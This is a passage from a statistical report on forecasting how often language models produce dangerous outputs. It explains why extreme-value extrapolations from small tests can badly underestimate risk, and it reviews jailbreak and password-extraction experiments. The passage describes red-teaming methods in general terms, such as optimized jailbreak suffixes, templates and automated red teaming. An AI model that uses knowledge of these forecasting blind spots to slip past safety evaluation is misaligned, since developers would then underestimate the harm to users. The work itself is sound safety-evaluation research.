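| Power law, x^(−α) | Falls only as (log(1/ε))^(−α) | In no domain of attraction |
| Reversed Weibull, because p cannot exceed some c < 1 | Zero once ε is below −log c | Reversed Weibull, end at c, same shape as ψ |

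The tail of ψ can follow a power law even though p has an upper bound. Queries with p extremely close to 1 are then much more common than the line predicts, and 1/(−log p), which equals e^ψ, has what Wadsworth and colleagues call a log-Pareto tail. This is their example of a tail outside every domain of attraction.

The last row describes a cap on p. For example, if no query can push p above 0.5, ψ cannot exceed 0.37, and a line that continues beyond 0.37 predicts queries that do not exist. A cap is plausible when the target is one exact sentence, since even a fully successful jailbreak may leave most of the probability on other wordings. The cap makes little difference to a forecast that stays well below it.

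The behavior near p = 1 is also a poor guide to the range where the test data lie. On the fitted line, the local shape of the distribution of p is σ(−log p − 1). In the worked example, this is −1/8 near p = 1, which gives a reversed Weibull tail, but it is 1.6 at p = 10⁻⁶, where the highest test query lies. A power-law tail with ξ = 1.6 is so heavy that its mean is infinite.

Extreme value theory does not settle which scale to use in that range. Log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), also cover the whole real line and always convert back to valid probabilities. They are almost equal to ψ when p is close to 1, so an exponential tail in the log odds implies an exponential tail in ψ with the same σ. At small p, however, they are close to log p and far from ψ. The two lines below pass through the same two test quantiles from the worked example, 10⁻⁸ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁶ at n = 1,000:

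| n | Line in ψ | Line in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0029 | 0.50 |

A straight line in ψ and a straight line in log odds both put ψ in the Gumbel domain. Only one of the appendix's two arguments, the analogy with training, supports the line in ψ over the other, because a power law in −log p is straight in ψ but not in log odds. Without that analogy, choosing between the forecasts of 0.0029 and 0.50 requires evidence from real models.

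## How far short does the forecast fall when the true tail is heavy?

The Gumbel-tail forecast is too low when log survival flattens beyond the test data, because very high scores are then more common than the extended line predicts. Two hypothetical tails show how large the error can get, one in which the elicitation probability p follows a power law and one in which the score ψ does. Neither describes a measured model, although a few dangerous queries among many ordinary ones can produce similar tails.

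### A power law in p

Suppose that elicitation probabilities follow

P(p > x) = (x/10⁻¹²)^(−0.5), for x from 10⁻¹² up to 1

As x approaches 1, this falls to 10⁻⁶ and no further. The remaining one query in a million has p = 1 and produces the behavior every time. Setting the formula equal to 1/n gives

Q_p(n) = 10⁻¹² · n²

The tail quantile is 10⁻⁸ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁶ at n = 1,000. These are the two test quantiles of the fit by hand, so the tester draws the same line as before and makes the same forecasts:

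| n | True Q_p(n) | Forecast | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0029 | 340 |

The log errors are 0.5, 1.4 and 2.5. They grow because the true −log p falls by 4.6 with every tenfold increase in n, from 18.4 to 13.8, 9.2, 4.6 and 0, whereas the line's prediction shrinks to 0.75 times its previous value. The two agree at the first two values, the only ones the test covers.

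The same disagreement appears as a bend in the score. Since log p = −e^(−ψ), the log survival of the score is

log S(ψ) = 0.5e^(−ψ) − 13.8

The true curve's slope is −0.5e^(−ψ), which is −9.2 at n = 100, −6.9 at n = 1,000 and −2.3 at n = 100,000. The fitted slope of −8 is a fair average over the test range, and the change in slope would be hard to detect from ten noisy scores. Beyond that range, the true curve levels off at −13.8, the logarithm of one in a million, while the fitted line keeps falling.

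The reciprocal hazard rate is h(ψ) = 2e^ψ, which is its own derivative. The local shape is therefore

ξₙ = 2e^(Q_ψ(n)) = 1/(0.5 × (−log Q_p(n)))

The local shape is 0.14 at n = 1,000, 0.22 at n = 10,000 and 0.43 at n = 100,000, and it grows without limit as n approaches a million. Over the range that matters to the forecaster, the scores look as if they came from the Fréchet family, with a tail that appears heavier as n rises. Log-normal scores also have a positive local shape, but it shrinks as n rises.

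Fitting the shape instead of setting it to zero would remove only part of the error. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) explains that maximum likelihood estimates of the shape tend to lie closer to the local value than to the limit, and that the value they estimate changes as the threshold rises. Even a forecaster who knew the exact scale and local shape at n = 1,000, both 0.14, and extrapolated with them would forecast 0.0047 for 100,000 queries and 0.084 for a million, which are about 2 and 12 times too low. Correcting for the later rise in the shape would require knowing how fast it changes. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, call the functions that describe this change extremely difficult to estimate.

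A real model is unlikely to produce any behavior with complete certainty, but the forecasts are still far too low when no query has p = 1. Replacing p with the odds p/(1 − p) in the power law removes such queries and leaves the small probabilities almost unchanged. This gives the straight line in log odds from the comparison of scales. The true quantile is then 0.0099 at 100,000 queries and 0.50 at a million, so the forecasts are about 23 and 170 times too low. This version of the tail belongs to the Gumbel domain, so the forecaster has chosen the right limiting family. The forecasts still miss because the slope near p = 1 is −0.5 instead of −8.

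### How the error reaches the three risk measures

A bend in the tail changes the forecast of behavior frequency far more than the forecast of worst-query risk, as did a threefold change in one test probability in the fit by hand.

For the power law in p, the true score at n = 100,000 is −1.53 (p = 0.01), while the line gives −2.05. Converted back to probabilities, this gap of 0.52 is the factor of 24 in the table. The forecast also underestimates how often queries exceed p = 0.01. The true frequency is one in 100,000. On the line, log survival falls by 8 for each unit of score, so the gap of 0.52 in score becomes a gap of about 4.2 in log survival. The forecast frequency is therefore too low by a factor of e^4.2, or about 66.

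At higher thresholds the line and the true curve are further apart, and the exponential turns the extra distance into enormous factors:

| Threshold τ | True fraction above τ | Forecast fraction | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 66 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5,300 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 36 million |

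Among a billion deployment queries, about 1,400 would each produce the behavior more than half the time. The forecast is 0.00004 such queries, which a developer would reasonably treat as zero.

The forecast of worst-query risk cannot be wrong by this much, because p never exceeds 1. A forecast of 0.0029 can be at most 340 times too low, and it is that far off here at a million queries. A forecast frequency can be arbitrarily close to zero, so its error has no such limit.

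Jones and colleagues saw this amplification in their log-normal baseline, whose moderate underestimates of the extreme quantiles led to extreme underestimates of behavior frequency. It is also familiar from rainfall statistics. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* compares two fits to daily rainfall in Venezuela, neither of which looked poor. A daily total of 410.4 mm would recur about every 600 years under one fit and every 30 million years under the other.

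Aggregate risk depends on the average elicitation probability. Write p̄ for the average over all queries. If the n queries are independent, the aggregate risk averaged over many possible deployments is

1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ

For the power law, p̄ is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Half comes from the one query in a million with p = 1, and half from queries with lower p. A million queries then have an average aggregate risk of 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. The simulated deployment described earlier, which combines the test data with the fitted line, has a p̄ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and gives a risk of 3%. If the power law used odds in place of p, the true risk would be 79%, so the queries that always fail make little difference here too.

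Even a short forecast can badly underestimate aggregate risk. For 10,000 queries, the worst-query forecast is only about 3 times too low, but the aggregate risk forecast is about 65 times too low (0.03%, compared with a true average of 2%). A deployment of this size has a 1% chance of including a query with p = 1 and a small chance of including one with p between 0.01 and 1. Most deployments contain neither, but the few that do raise the average. The fitted line makes these queries so rare that they add almost nothing to the forecast.

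For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the upward bias of the ten-point fit offsets roughly a third of the shortfall on average. The power law produces a shortfall of 0.52 in the score at that distance, and Schwarzer and Niekum's figures imply a bias of about 0.19 on a line with slope −8.

### A Fréchet tail in ψ

The power law in p has a local shape that keeps changing. For a case where the shape is constant, suppose that 1% of queries have scores above u = −3, which corresponds to p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, and that the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.3 and σ = 0.3. Because ξ and σ are equal here, the formulas simplify to

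S(ψ) = 0.01 · (1 + (ψ + 3))^(−1/0.3)

Q_ψ(n) = (n/100)^0.3 − 4

For n = 10,000, the true score of the worst query is 100^0.3 − 4, or −0.02, which corresponds to p = 0.36. An exponential tail with the same threshold and scale gives −3 + 0.3 log 100, or −1.62, which corresponds to p = 0.0064, so its forecast of p is about 56 times too low.

A query counts toward the behavior frequency at τ = 0.5 if its score exceeds 0.37, which is 3.37 above the threshold. The true fraction of queries above that score is 0.01 × 4.37^(−3.33), or one in 13,600. The exponential tail gives 0.01 × e^(−3.37/0.3), or one in 7.5 million, which is about 550 times too low.

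The exponential tail fails because its scale is fixed. In a generalized Pareto tail, raising the threshold from u to v changes the scale from σ to σ + ξ(v − u) (Belzile and Davison). In this example the scale is 0.30 at n = 100, 0.60 at n = 1,000 and 1.19 at n = 10,000. With each tenfold increase in n, the scale roughly doubles and the slope of log survival roughly halves.

Using the scale at the threshold makes the exponential forecast look worse than a real Gumbel-tail forecast would be. With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores spread over the part of the tail where the slope is already falling, so the fitted line picks up some of the change. A line through the true quantiles at n = 100 and n = 1,000 has a scale of 0.43 and gives intermediate forecasts:

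| Measure | True value | Exponential, scale 0.30 | Line through Q_ψ(100) and Q_ψ(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, n = 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.0064 | 0.064 |
| Fraction above τ = 0.5 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Average aggregate risk, n = 10,000 | 64% | 4% | 23% |

The line is 5.6 times too low for the worst query and 18 times too low for the frequency. These errors are serious but much smaller than the factors of 56 and 550, and they are a fairer guide to the errors a tester with 1,000 queries would get. The aggregate risk is only 2.8 times too low, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the true value is already well over half.

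### Why longer forecasts have larger errors

Suppose the forecaster knew the true score at the test size m and the true slope there, and extended a straight line from that point to n. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* shows that the error in such an extrapolation is the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion. Written in terms of log n, the tail quantile of the score has first derivative h and second derivative ξₙh. The leading term of the shortfall is therefore

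½ · ξ_m · h(Q_ψ(m)) · (log(n/m))²

Here ξ_m is the local shape at the test size. A positive value makes the forecast too low, and a negative value makes it too high. Forecasting for 100 times the test size instead of 10 times doubles log(n/m), which quadruples this term. For the power law in p, the shortfall from m = 1,000 grows sixfold rather than fourfold, from 0.07 to 0.43, because the local shape rises beyond the test size.

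Albert, Dutfoy and Girard (2017), in *Etude de l'erreur relative d'approximation des quantiles extrêmes*, study the same extrapolation within the Gumbel domain, as a fraction of the true quantile. Their formulas contain the factor (log n/log m − 1)², so the relevant distance is how much larger log n is than log m. Whether the error vanishes as tests grow depends on the percentage by which the quantile rises when log n rises by 1%. Call the limit of this percentage k:

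- If k is 0 or 1, the error vanishes for any fixed ratio of log n to log m. Exponential scores have k = 1.
- If k is any other finite number, the error vanishes only when the ratio itself tends to 1. Normal scores have k = 1/2.
- If k is infinite, the ratio must also approach 1 fast enough. Log-normal scores are an example.

With 1,000 test queries and a million deployed queries, the ratio is 2. Forecasting for a billion queries raises the ratio to 3 and quadruples the factor. Jones and colleagues suggest that going from their experiments to billions of queries needs "only" slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That is true of the distance along a straight line, but if the line bends, the error grows faster than the distance.

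A larger test helps if the deployment size stays the same. The next table gives the factor by which the worst-query forecast is too low for the power law in p, with the line drawn through the true quantiles at m/10 and m:

| Test size m | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 24 | 340 |
| 10,000 | – | 4.6 | 60 |
| 100,000 | – | – | 10 |

Increasing the test from 1,000 to 100,000 queries reduces the error at a million from a factor of 340 to a factor of 10. But the forecasts for ten times the test size, on the diagonal, get worse as the test grows, with the error rising from a factor of 3.2 to 4.6 to 10. For scores in the Gumbel domain, the theory predicts that this error will shrink once the test is large enough. At these test sizes, the bend is still getting sharper, so a developer who had validated the method on tenfold forecasts from 1,000 queries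 would be too confident about tenfold forecasts from 100,000.

When scores have a true Fréchet tail, larger tests never make the tail straight. Schwarzer and Niekum find that for Pareto tails, the error their approximation leaves out stays comparable to the noise of the fit at every test size. In the example with ξ = 0.3, the shortfall at a given n/m remains a fixed multiple of the local scale, which keeps growing.

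The worst-query log error can nevertheless fall as the forecast gets longer, because p cannot exceed 1. Take the line through Q_ψ(100) and Q_ψ(1,000) in the same example:

| n | True score | Line's score | True p | Line's p | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.02 | −1.01 | 0.36 | 0.064 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 3.94 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 | 0.98 | 0.99999 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

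The line's frequency forecasts get worse with distance. The fraction of queries above τ = 0.5 is 18 times higher than the line implies, and the fraction above τ = 0.99 is about 33,000 times higher. The worst-query forecasts alone would suggest that the line improves with distance, because their log error shrinks even as the gap in the score grows from 1 to 4 to 11.

### When the same line runs too high

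If log survival steepens beyond the test data, all the conclusions above reverse. The standard example is normal scores, which have a negative local shape. Belzile and Davison write that fits to normal data do find a negative shape.

If the true distribution is the normal distribution through the same two test quantiles, the line's worst-query forecast for a million queries is about 5 times too high. The true average aggregate risk is 1.2%, while the forecast is 3%. One query in 2.4 million exceeds τ = 0.001, while the forecast is one in 257,000. At τ = 0.5, the forecast frequency is about 3 × 10¹⁴ times too high, but this has no practical consequence because both frequencies are so small that a developer would expect no such query in a billion.

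A cap on p has a stronger effect. Suppose p never exceeds 0.001, as might happen when the target is one exact sentence. A reversed Weibull tail that ends at this cap and passes through the two test quantiles has ξ = −0.15. Its worst-query risk at a million queries is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the forecast is 20 times too high. The forecast also exceeds the cap beyond about 257,000 queries, which is impossible.

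All the tails in the next table have the same quantiles at n = 100 and n = 1,000, so the same line fits them all. The Fréchet row keeps ξ = 0.3 but uses a different scale from the earlier example, so that it passes through these two points:

| True tail | Q_p(100,000) | Q_p(1,000,000) | Forecast for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| p capped at 0.001 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 times too high |
| Normal scores | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 times too high |
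| Exponential scores | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0029 | Correct |
| Fréchet scores, ξ = 0.3 | 0.084 | 0.78 | 260 times too low |
| Power law in p | 0.01 | 1 | 340 times too low |

The underestimates are larger than the overestimates in these examples because of the tails chosen. A lower cap would make the overestimates larger. Jones and colleagues regard underestimates as the particular safety risk because they give developers a false sense of security, whereas an overestimate may delay a release or lead to unnecessary safeguards.

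In an experiment on choosing between two models for generating attack queries, Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts were slightly too high, and that the error grew with the length of the forecast. A thin tail would produce this pattern, but so would a perfectly straight one, because the upward bias of the ten-point fit also grows with n/m. So a developer cannot determine which way the tail bends from the direction of the error alone.

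## What if a small group of queries behaves differently?

A test can also mislead if it happens to contain none of a small group of queries that differ in kind from the rest, such as prompts built around one unusually effective jailbreak. Schwarzer and Niekum expect such groups because real prompts span many topics, most of them uncommon, and harmful prompts tend to cluster into kinds of attack. Flood forecasters face a similar problem with rivers that flood from both snowmelt and storms.

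### Where the tail bends

Suppose a fraction ε of queries belongs to a minority group. Write S₁ for the survival function of the majority and S₂ for that of the minority. A random query then exceeds x with probability

S(x) = (1 − ε)S₁(x) + εS₂(x)

When ε is small, the first term dominates at low scores, and a plot of log survival follows the majority. If S₂ falls more slowly than S₁, the second term overtakes the first at the score where

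(1 − ε)S₁(x) = εS₂(x)

The plot bends there and follows the minority from then on.

To put numbers on this, let the majority follow the line from the fit by hand exactly, with its slope of −8. Let ε be 10⁻⁴, and let every minority query have p just above 0.5. All of them then exceed any lower value, so S₂ is 1 for scores up to 0.37 and

S(x) ≈ S₁(x) + 10⁻⁴

The two terms are equal at p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Above that point, log survival levels off near −9.2, the natural log of 1 in 10,000, and stays there until p reaches 0.5. At n = 1,000, the minority raises the true quantile only from 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, far too little to notice. Once n passes 10,000, the true quantile is above 0.5, while the line gives only 0.0029 even for a million queries.

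The forecasts for the other two measures are worse. At least one query in 10,000 exceeds τ = 0.5, but the line's forecast is one in 25 trillion, which is 2.5 billion times too low. A million deployed queries contain about 100 members of the group, which produce about 50 harmful answers on average, so the aggregate risk is practically 100%, while the forecast is 3%.

Choosing a better family for the majority would not help, because the line already fits the majority perfectly. Schwarzer and Niekum point out more generally that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. Their breakdown of the forecast error includes an "occupancy term" for this case, where the deployment contains the rare group and the test does not. The term is never negative and always pushes the forecast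 towards being too low.

### How often a test misses the group

A test of m independent queries contains no member of the group with probability (1 − ε)^m:

| Share of queries, ε | Chance that 1,000 test queries miss the group | Average number among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 37% | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 100 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 1 |

A group causes trouble when it is rare enough to be missing from the test but common enough to appear in deployment. With these test and deployment sizes, any group that makes up between 3 and 51 queries per million has at least a 95% chance of being absent from the test and at least a 95% chance of appearing in deployment. A larger deployment widens this range because even rarer groups become likely to appear.

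Schwarzer and Niekum built two experiments around such groups. In the first, a language model has instructions never to reveal a password, and the prompts try to extract it. Most prompts come from four families of jailbreak templates, but 0.32% carry a suffix that an algorithm optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts contains none of the optimized ones about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. In the second experiment, a simulated agent must cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps and the common ones contain none, so a test of 96 layouts also includes no layouts with traps about 87% of the time. In both experiments, the forecast for the untrained system is typically too low. Schwarzer and Niekum chose these proportions to produce that result, so the experiments demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how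 common it is in real traffic.

The system prompts that Jones and colleagues used to study misaligned actions fall into more ordinary groups. They combined 21 domains, 15 tones, three levels of specificity and three levels of reliance on examples, and generated 35 prompts for each of the 2,835 combinations. If exactly one combination made the model dangerous, a test of 1,000 prompts would miss it about 70% of the time, and a deployment of 90,000 prompts would include about 32 from that combination.

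Their misuse queries are probably more uniform. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries by giving one instruction to one model. Real users write for many different reasons, so a straight tail among the generated queries is weak evidence that real traffic contains no separate group.

### When one or two members enter the top ten

With ε = 10⁻⁴, about one test in ten does include a member of the group. Its score of 0.37 then takes first place, far above the highest majority score of −2.63, and every majority query drops one rank. The next table gives the ten-point fit for 1,000 test queries, assuming that the majority's highest scores lie exactly where their line puts them:

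| Group members in the test | Chance | Fitted slope | Forecast fraction above τ = 0.5 | Compared with the true 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −8.0 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.5 billion times too low |
| 1 | 9% | −0.57 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 times too high |
| 2 | 0.5% | −0.47 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 14 times too high |

A single query makes the fitted line fourteen times less steep. Least squares gives a point more influence the further it lies from the average score, and this query is so far from the average that the line nearly passes through it. The method assigns the top query a survival probability of 1/1,001, so the forecast frequency is close to one in 1,000 regardless of the group's true size.

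The new line describes neither group. It predicts that about one query in 300 exceeds p = 0.001, when the true figure is about one in 10,000. It also predicts many queries between the two groups, where there are almost none. The outlier would be obvious on a graph. A tester who discarded it and refitted the line to majority queries alone would again get one in 25 trillion.

Averaged over many tests, the forecast frequency would be about 0.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is nearly correct. But nine in ten testers would get a forecast of practically zero, and the tenth would get one about nine times too high.

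The average also shouldn't reassure a developer who needs a forecast only because the test found nothing alarming. Jones and colleagues evaluated their frequency forecasts for misaligned actions only on test sets where every elicitation probability was below 0.5. This is the case that matters in practice, but if a rare group of queries exists, the selection keeps test sets that contain none of them and drops those that do.

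### What a clean test can rule out

Without any assumption about the tail, a test can still limit how common the dangerous queries are. Let f be the fraction of all queries that exceed τ. The chance that none of m test queries exceeds it is (1 − f)^m. If f is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean test would be a surprising result. The 95% upper bound is the f at which the chance is exactly 5%:

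(1 − f)^m = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The 3 comes from −log 0.05, which is 2.996. For 1,000 queries, the bound is 0.003. The bound covers every kind of query, including groups the developer hasn't thought of, as long as the test is a random sample of future queries. The same formula gives the test size needed for a 95% chance of sampling at least one member of a group that makes up a fraction ε of queries. That size is 3/ε, or 30,000 queries when ε is 10⁻⁴.

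The bound stays the same as the threshold rises. In the fit by hand, the highest test probability was 10⁻⁶, so the test gives the same limit for every τ from there up:

| Threshold τ | Bound without a tail assumption | Gumbel-tail forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last two columns differ because of the assumption that the line continues. For τ = 0.5, this assumption lowers the figure by a factor of about 75 billion.

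The bound is also often far too high. Jones and colleagues forecast misuse frequencies only where the true fraction was below 1/m, so the bound of 3/m was always more than three times the true value. If the true fraction is one in 100,000, a clean test of 1,000 queries gives a bound 300 times the true value. A developer who reported only the bound would report the same risk for a safe model as for a dangerous one that passed the same test.

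The data alone provide almost no information about the worst query. If no test query exceeds τ, the observed fraction is zero, and the formula that Angell and colleagues use gives a zero chance that any deployed query will exceed τ. Using the upper bound of 0.003 instead of zero gives a chance of practically 100% for a million queries. To show at 95% confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the developer would need to test about 58 times as many queries as will be deployed and find none that exceed τ.

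A single hit also leaves the frequency uncertain. If one of 1,000 sampled queries exceeds τ, the standard 95% interval for the frequency runs from about 0.000025 to 0.0056, and the upper end is more than 200 times the lower.

### Many groups can add up to a Fréchet tail

Groups can also differ only in how quickly their tails decay. Suppose queries span many topics, and within each topic the scores above a threshold u have an exponential tail. The Gumbel-tail method would then be right for each topic separately, but if log survival falls faster in some topics than in others, the pooled tail is not exponential.

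Let Y be the excess over u, and let Λ be the rate of the topic that the query comes from, so that log survival within the topic has slope −Λ. Pooling the topics means averaging over Λ:

P(Y > y) = E[e^(−Λy)]

If Λ follows a gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities, with shape β and rate α, the average is

P(Y > y) = (1 + y/α)^(−β)

This is a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ = α/β and shape ξ = 1/β. In *Spatial hierarchical modeling of threshold exceedances using rate mixtures*, Yadav, Huser and Opitz (2019) start from this known result to build models of extreme rainfall in Germany.

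With β = 3.33 and α = 1, the result has ξ = 0.3 and σ = 0.3, which is the Fréchet tail in ψ from the earlier example. The rates have an average of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 1.83. Topics that all have straight tails can therefore combine to produce a tail for which the exponential forecast was 56 times too low, if their slopes typically differ from the average by about half of it. As β grows, the rates draw closer together relative to their average, and ξ approaches zero.

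Slow topics make up a larger share of the queries at higher scores. Among queries with an excess above y, the rate has a gamma distribution with the same shape β, but its average falls from β/α to β/(α + y). In the example, topics with a rate below 1 supply about 5% of the queries above u, but about 76% of those above p = 0.5. That 5% is about one query in 2,000 overall, so a test of 1,000 queries has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A test can therefore miss the most dangerous topics in a gamma mixture, much as it can miss a single rare group.

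Pooling topics with exponential tails can bend log survival upwards but never downwards, whether or not the rates follow a gamma distribution. The slope of log survival at y is minus the average rate among the queries above y, and the derivative of that slope is the variance of the rate among those queries, which cannot be negative. When log survival bends upwards, an extended straight line is too low.

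The strength of the bend depends on how common very slow topics are. Yadav and colleagues use Breiman's lemma to show that if 1/Λ has a power-law tail, the pooled excess has one with the same exponent. Only the rates near zero matter for this. If rates near zero are exponentially rare instead, the pooled tail can be a stretched exponential, falling like exp(−c√y) for some positive c, and log survival still bends upwards.

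With finitely many topics, the one with the slowest-decaying tail eventually dominates and log survival becomes straight again, so the limiting shape is zero. This may happen only far beyond any realistic deployment size. *Modeling Falling Backgrounds with Exponential Mixtures* (2026) cites the result that mixtures of exponentials can approximate any function in a broad class arbitrarily closely, including generalized Pareto densities with positive ξ. A finite set of topics can therefore closely match a Fréchet tail over the whole range that a developer cares about.

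Topics can also differ without lasting harm to the line. If they share a slope and differ only in how common their high scores are, the pooled tail is straight with that slope. If the scores within each topic are normal with the same variance, and the topic averages are also normal, the pooled scores are exactly normal and the line runs too high.

There is some evidence against heavy pooled tails. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four open-weight models complete 30,000 prompts each and used a classifier to score each completion's toxicity. On a log-odds scale, the estimated shapes for the top 1% of scores ranged from −0.18 to about zero, so the prompts did not produce a Fréchet tail, whatever mix of topics they contained. However, these scores measure how toxic a single completion is, not how likely a query is to elicit a toxic one. The top 1% also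 contains only 300 completions for each model, and a group with ε = 10⁻⁴ would supply about three of them.

### A rare group or a changed distribution

So far, we have assumed that the minority has the same share of the test and deployment distributions, and that the test misses it by chance. A larger random test will eventually find it, and the 3/m bound already allows for it. If the share changes between test and deployment, neither is true. Suppose a jailbreak used in one query in a million spreads online until it appears in one in 100. A million deployed queries then contain 10,000 copies instead of one, and a test of older queries, however large, cannot reveal this.

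A test can also exclude a group by design. Jones and colleagues removed every query that contained the keyword of the target answer, to represent attackers who do not already know the answer. They filtered both the test and deployment sets, so the comparison between them is fair. But some real users would mention the keyword, and a forecast from the filtered queries does not cover them. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but note that a beta test does not account for changes over time.

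A small change in the distribution can ruin a forecast. Replacing one query in 10,000 with one from the dangerous group raises the worst-query risk for a million queries from about 0.003 to above 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures and still have tail quantiles arbitrarily far apart at a large enough deployment size. They also tested a shift in the password experiment, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The average squared forecast error for the untrained model rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

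How often a behavior occurs therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define that distribution explicitly by using a second language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, so that every prompt has a definite probability. They then estimate how often a model's answers become extremely long or repetitive. Across 12 models, the estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates to expect in deployment.

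Automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make the model fail, can find a dangerous group of queries that a random test would miss. But as Eshra and colleagues point out, it does so by moving away from the original distribution, so the failures it finds don't show how often users will cause them. Stratified sampling, which tests each group separately and weights the results by the group's share of traffic, can estimate that frequency, but only if the groups and their shares are known.

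## What do tests on language models show?

The tails so far have been hypothetical. Most of the evidence about real ones comes from Jones and colleagues' experiments with their own method. Their forecasts usually beat the log-normal baseline and were more often too high than too low. In a later test on real user prompts, forecasts were too low for every model covered.

### How the misuse experiments worked

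Jones and colleagues picked 19 topics, ten chemical and nine biological. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out dangerous instructions. They tested the queries on four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and each one's base model (the version before safety training).

To check a forecast, they split the queries for a topic into a test set of m queries (100 to 1,000) and a non-overlapping deployment set of n queries (10,000 to 90,000). They fitted the line to the test set, forecast the worst-query risk, and compared it with the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set.

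They report most results as log errors. The log error is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten in either direction. The mean log errors were:

| Experiment | Risk measure | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, one fixed sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, one keyword | Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
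| Misuse, one fixed sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, single questions | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, single questions | Behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method outperforms the baseline in every row, but the baseline is weak because it lets ordinary queries determine the tail. For a developer who has to act on the forecast, the absolute size of the errors matters more than this comparison.

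### Worst-query risk: mostly close, sometimes far off

A mean log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have had an average log error of at least 3.4, or a factor of about 2,500, even if every forecast within a factor of ten had a log error of exactly 1.

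These errors mattered little in practice, because the chance that a model writes one exact sentence is usually tiny. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02. A forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ for a true value of 10⁻¹² has a log error of 2, but no developer would act differently on the two numbers. Small errors in the score also cause large log errors when p is this small. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, an error of 0.1 in the score changes p by about a factor of ten.

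Some error is unavoidable because the worst of n queries is random. Even if the hand-fitted line were exactly right and the forecaster knew Q(100,000) exactly, the average log error would be about 0.4.

The errors for different test and deployment sizes show how much larger tests help:

| Test size m | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 80,000 | n = 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
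| 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.81 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.21 |

The error usually falls as you move down a column. It also falls when m and n grow together: with n fixed at 100 times m, it drops from 2.15 (m = 100) to 1.84 (m = 200) to 1.71 (m = 500). For the power law in p, forecasts at a fixed ratio of n to m got worse as the test grew, so these figures are mild evidence against a bend that keeps sharpening at these sizes.

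The rows are harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues write that both methods get worse as n increases, but with 100 test queries the Gumbel-tail error drops from 2.15 to 1.33. The error falls in all four rows between 80,000 and 90,000 queries, though there is no theoretical reason for an improvement. The cause may be the filter that removed queries containing the answer's keyword. If it left some topics with fewer than 90,000 queries, the last column would exclude those topics, and the rest may have been easier to forecast.

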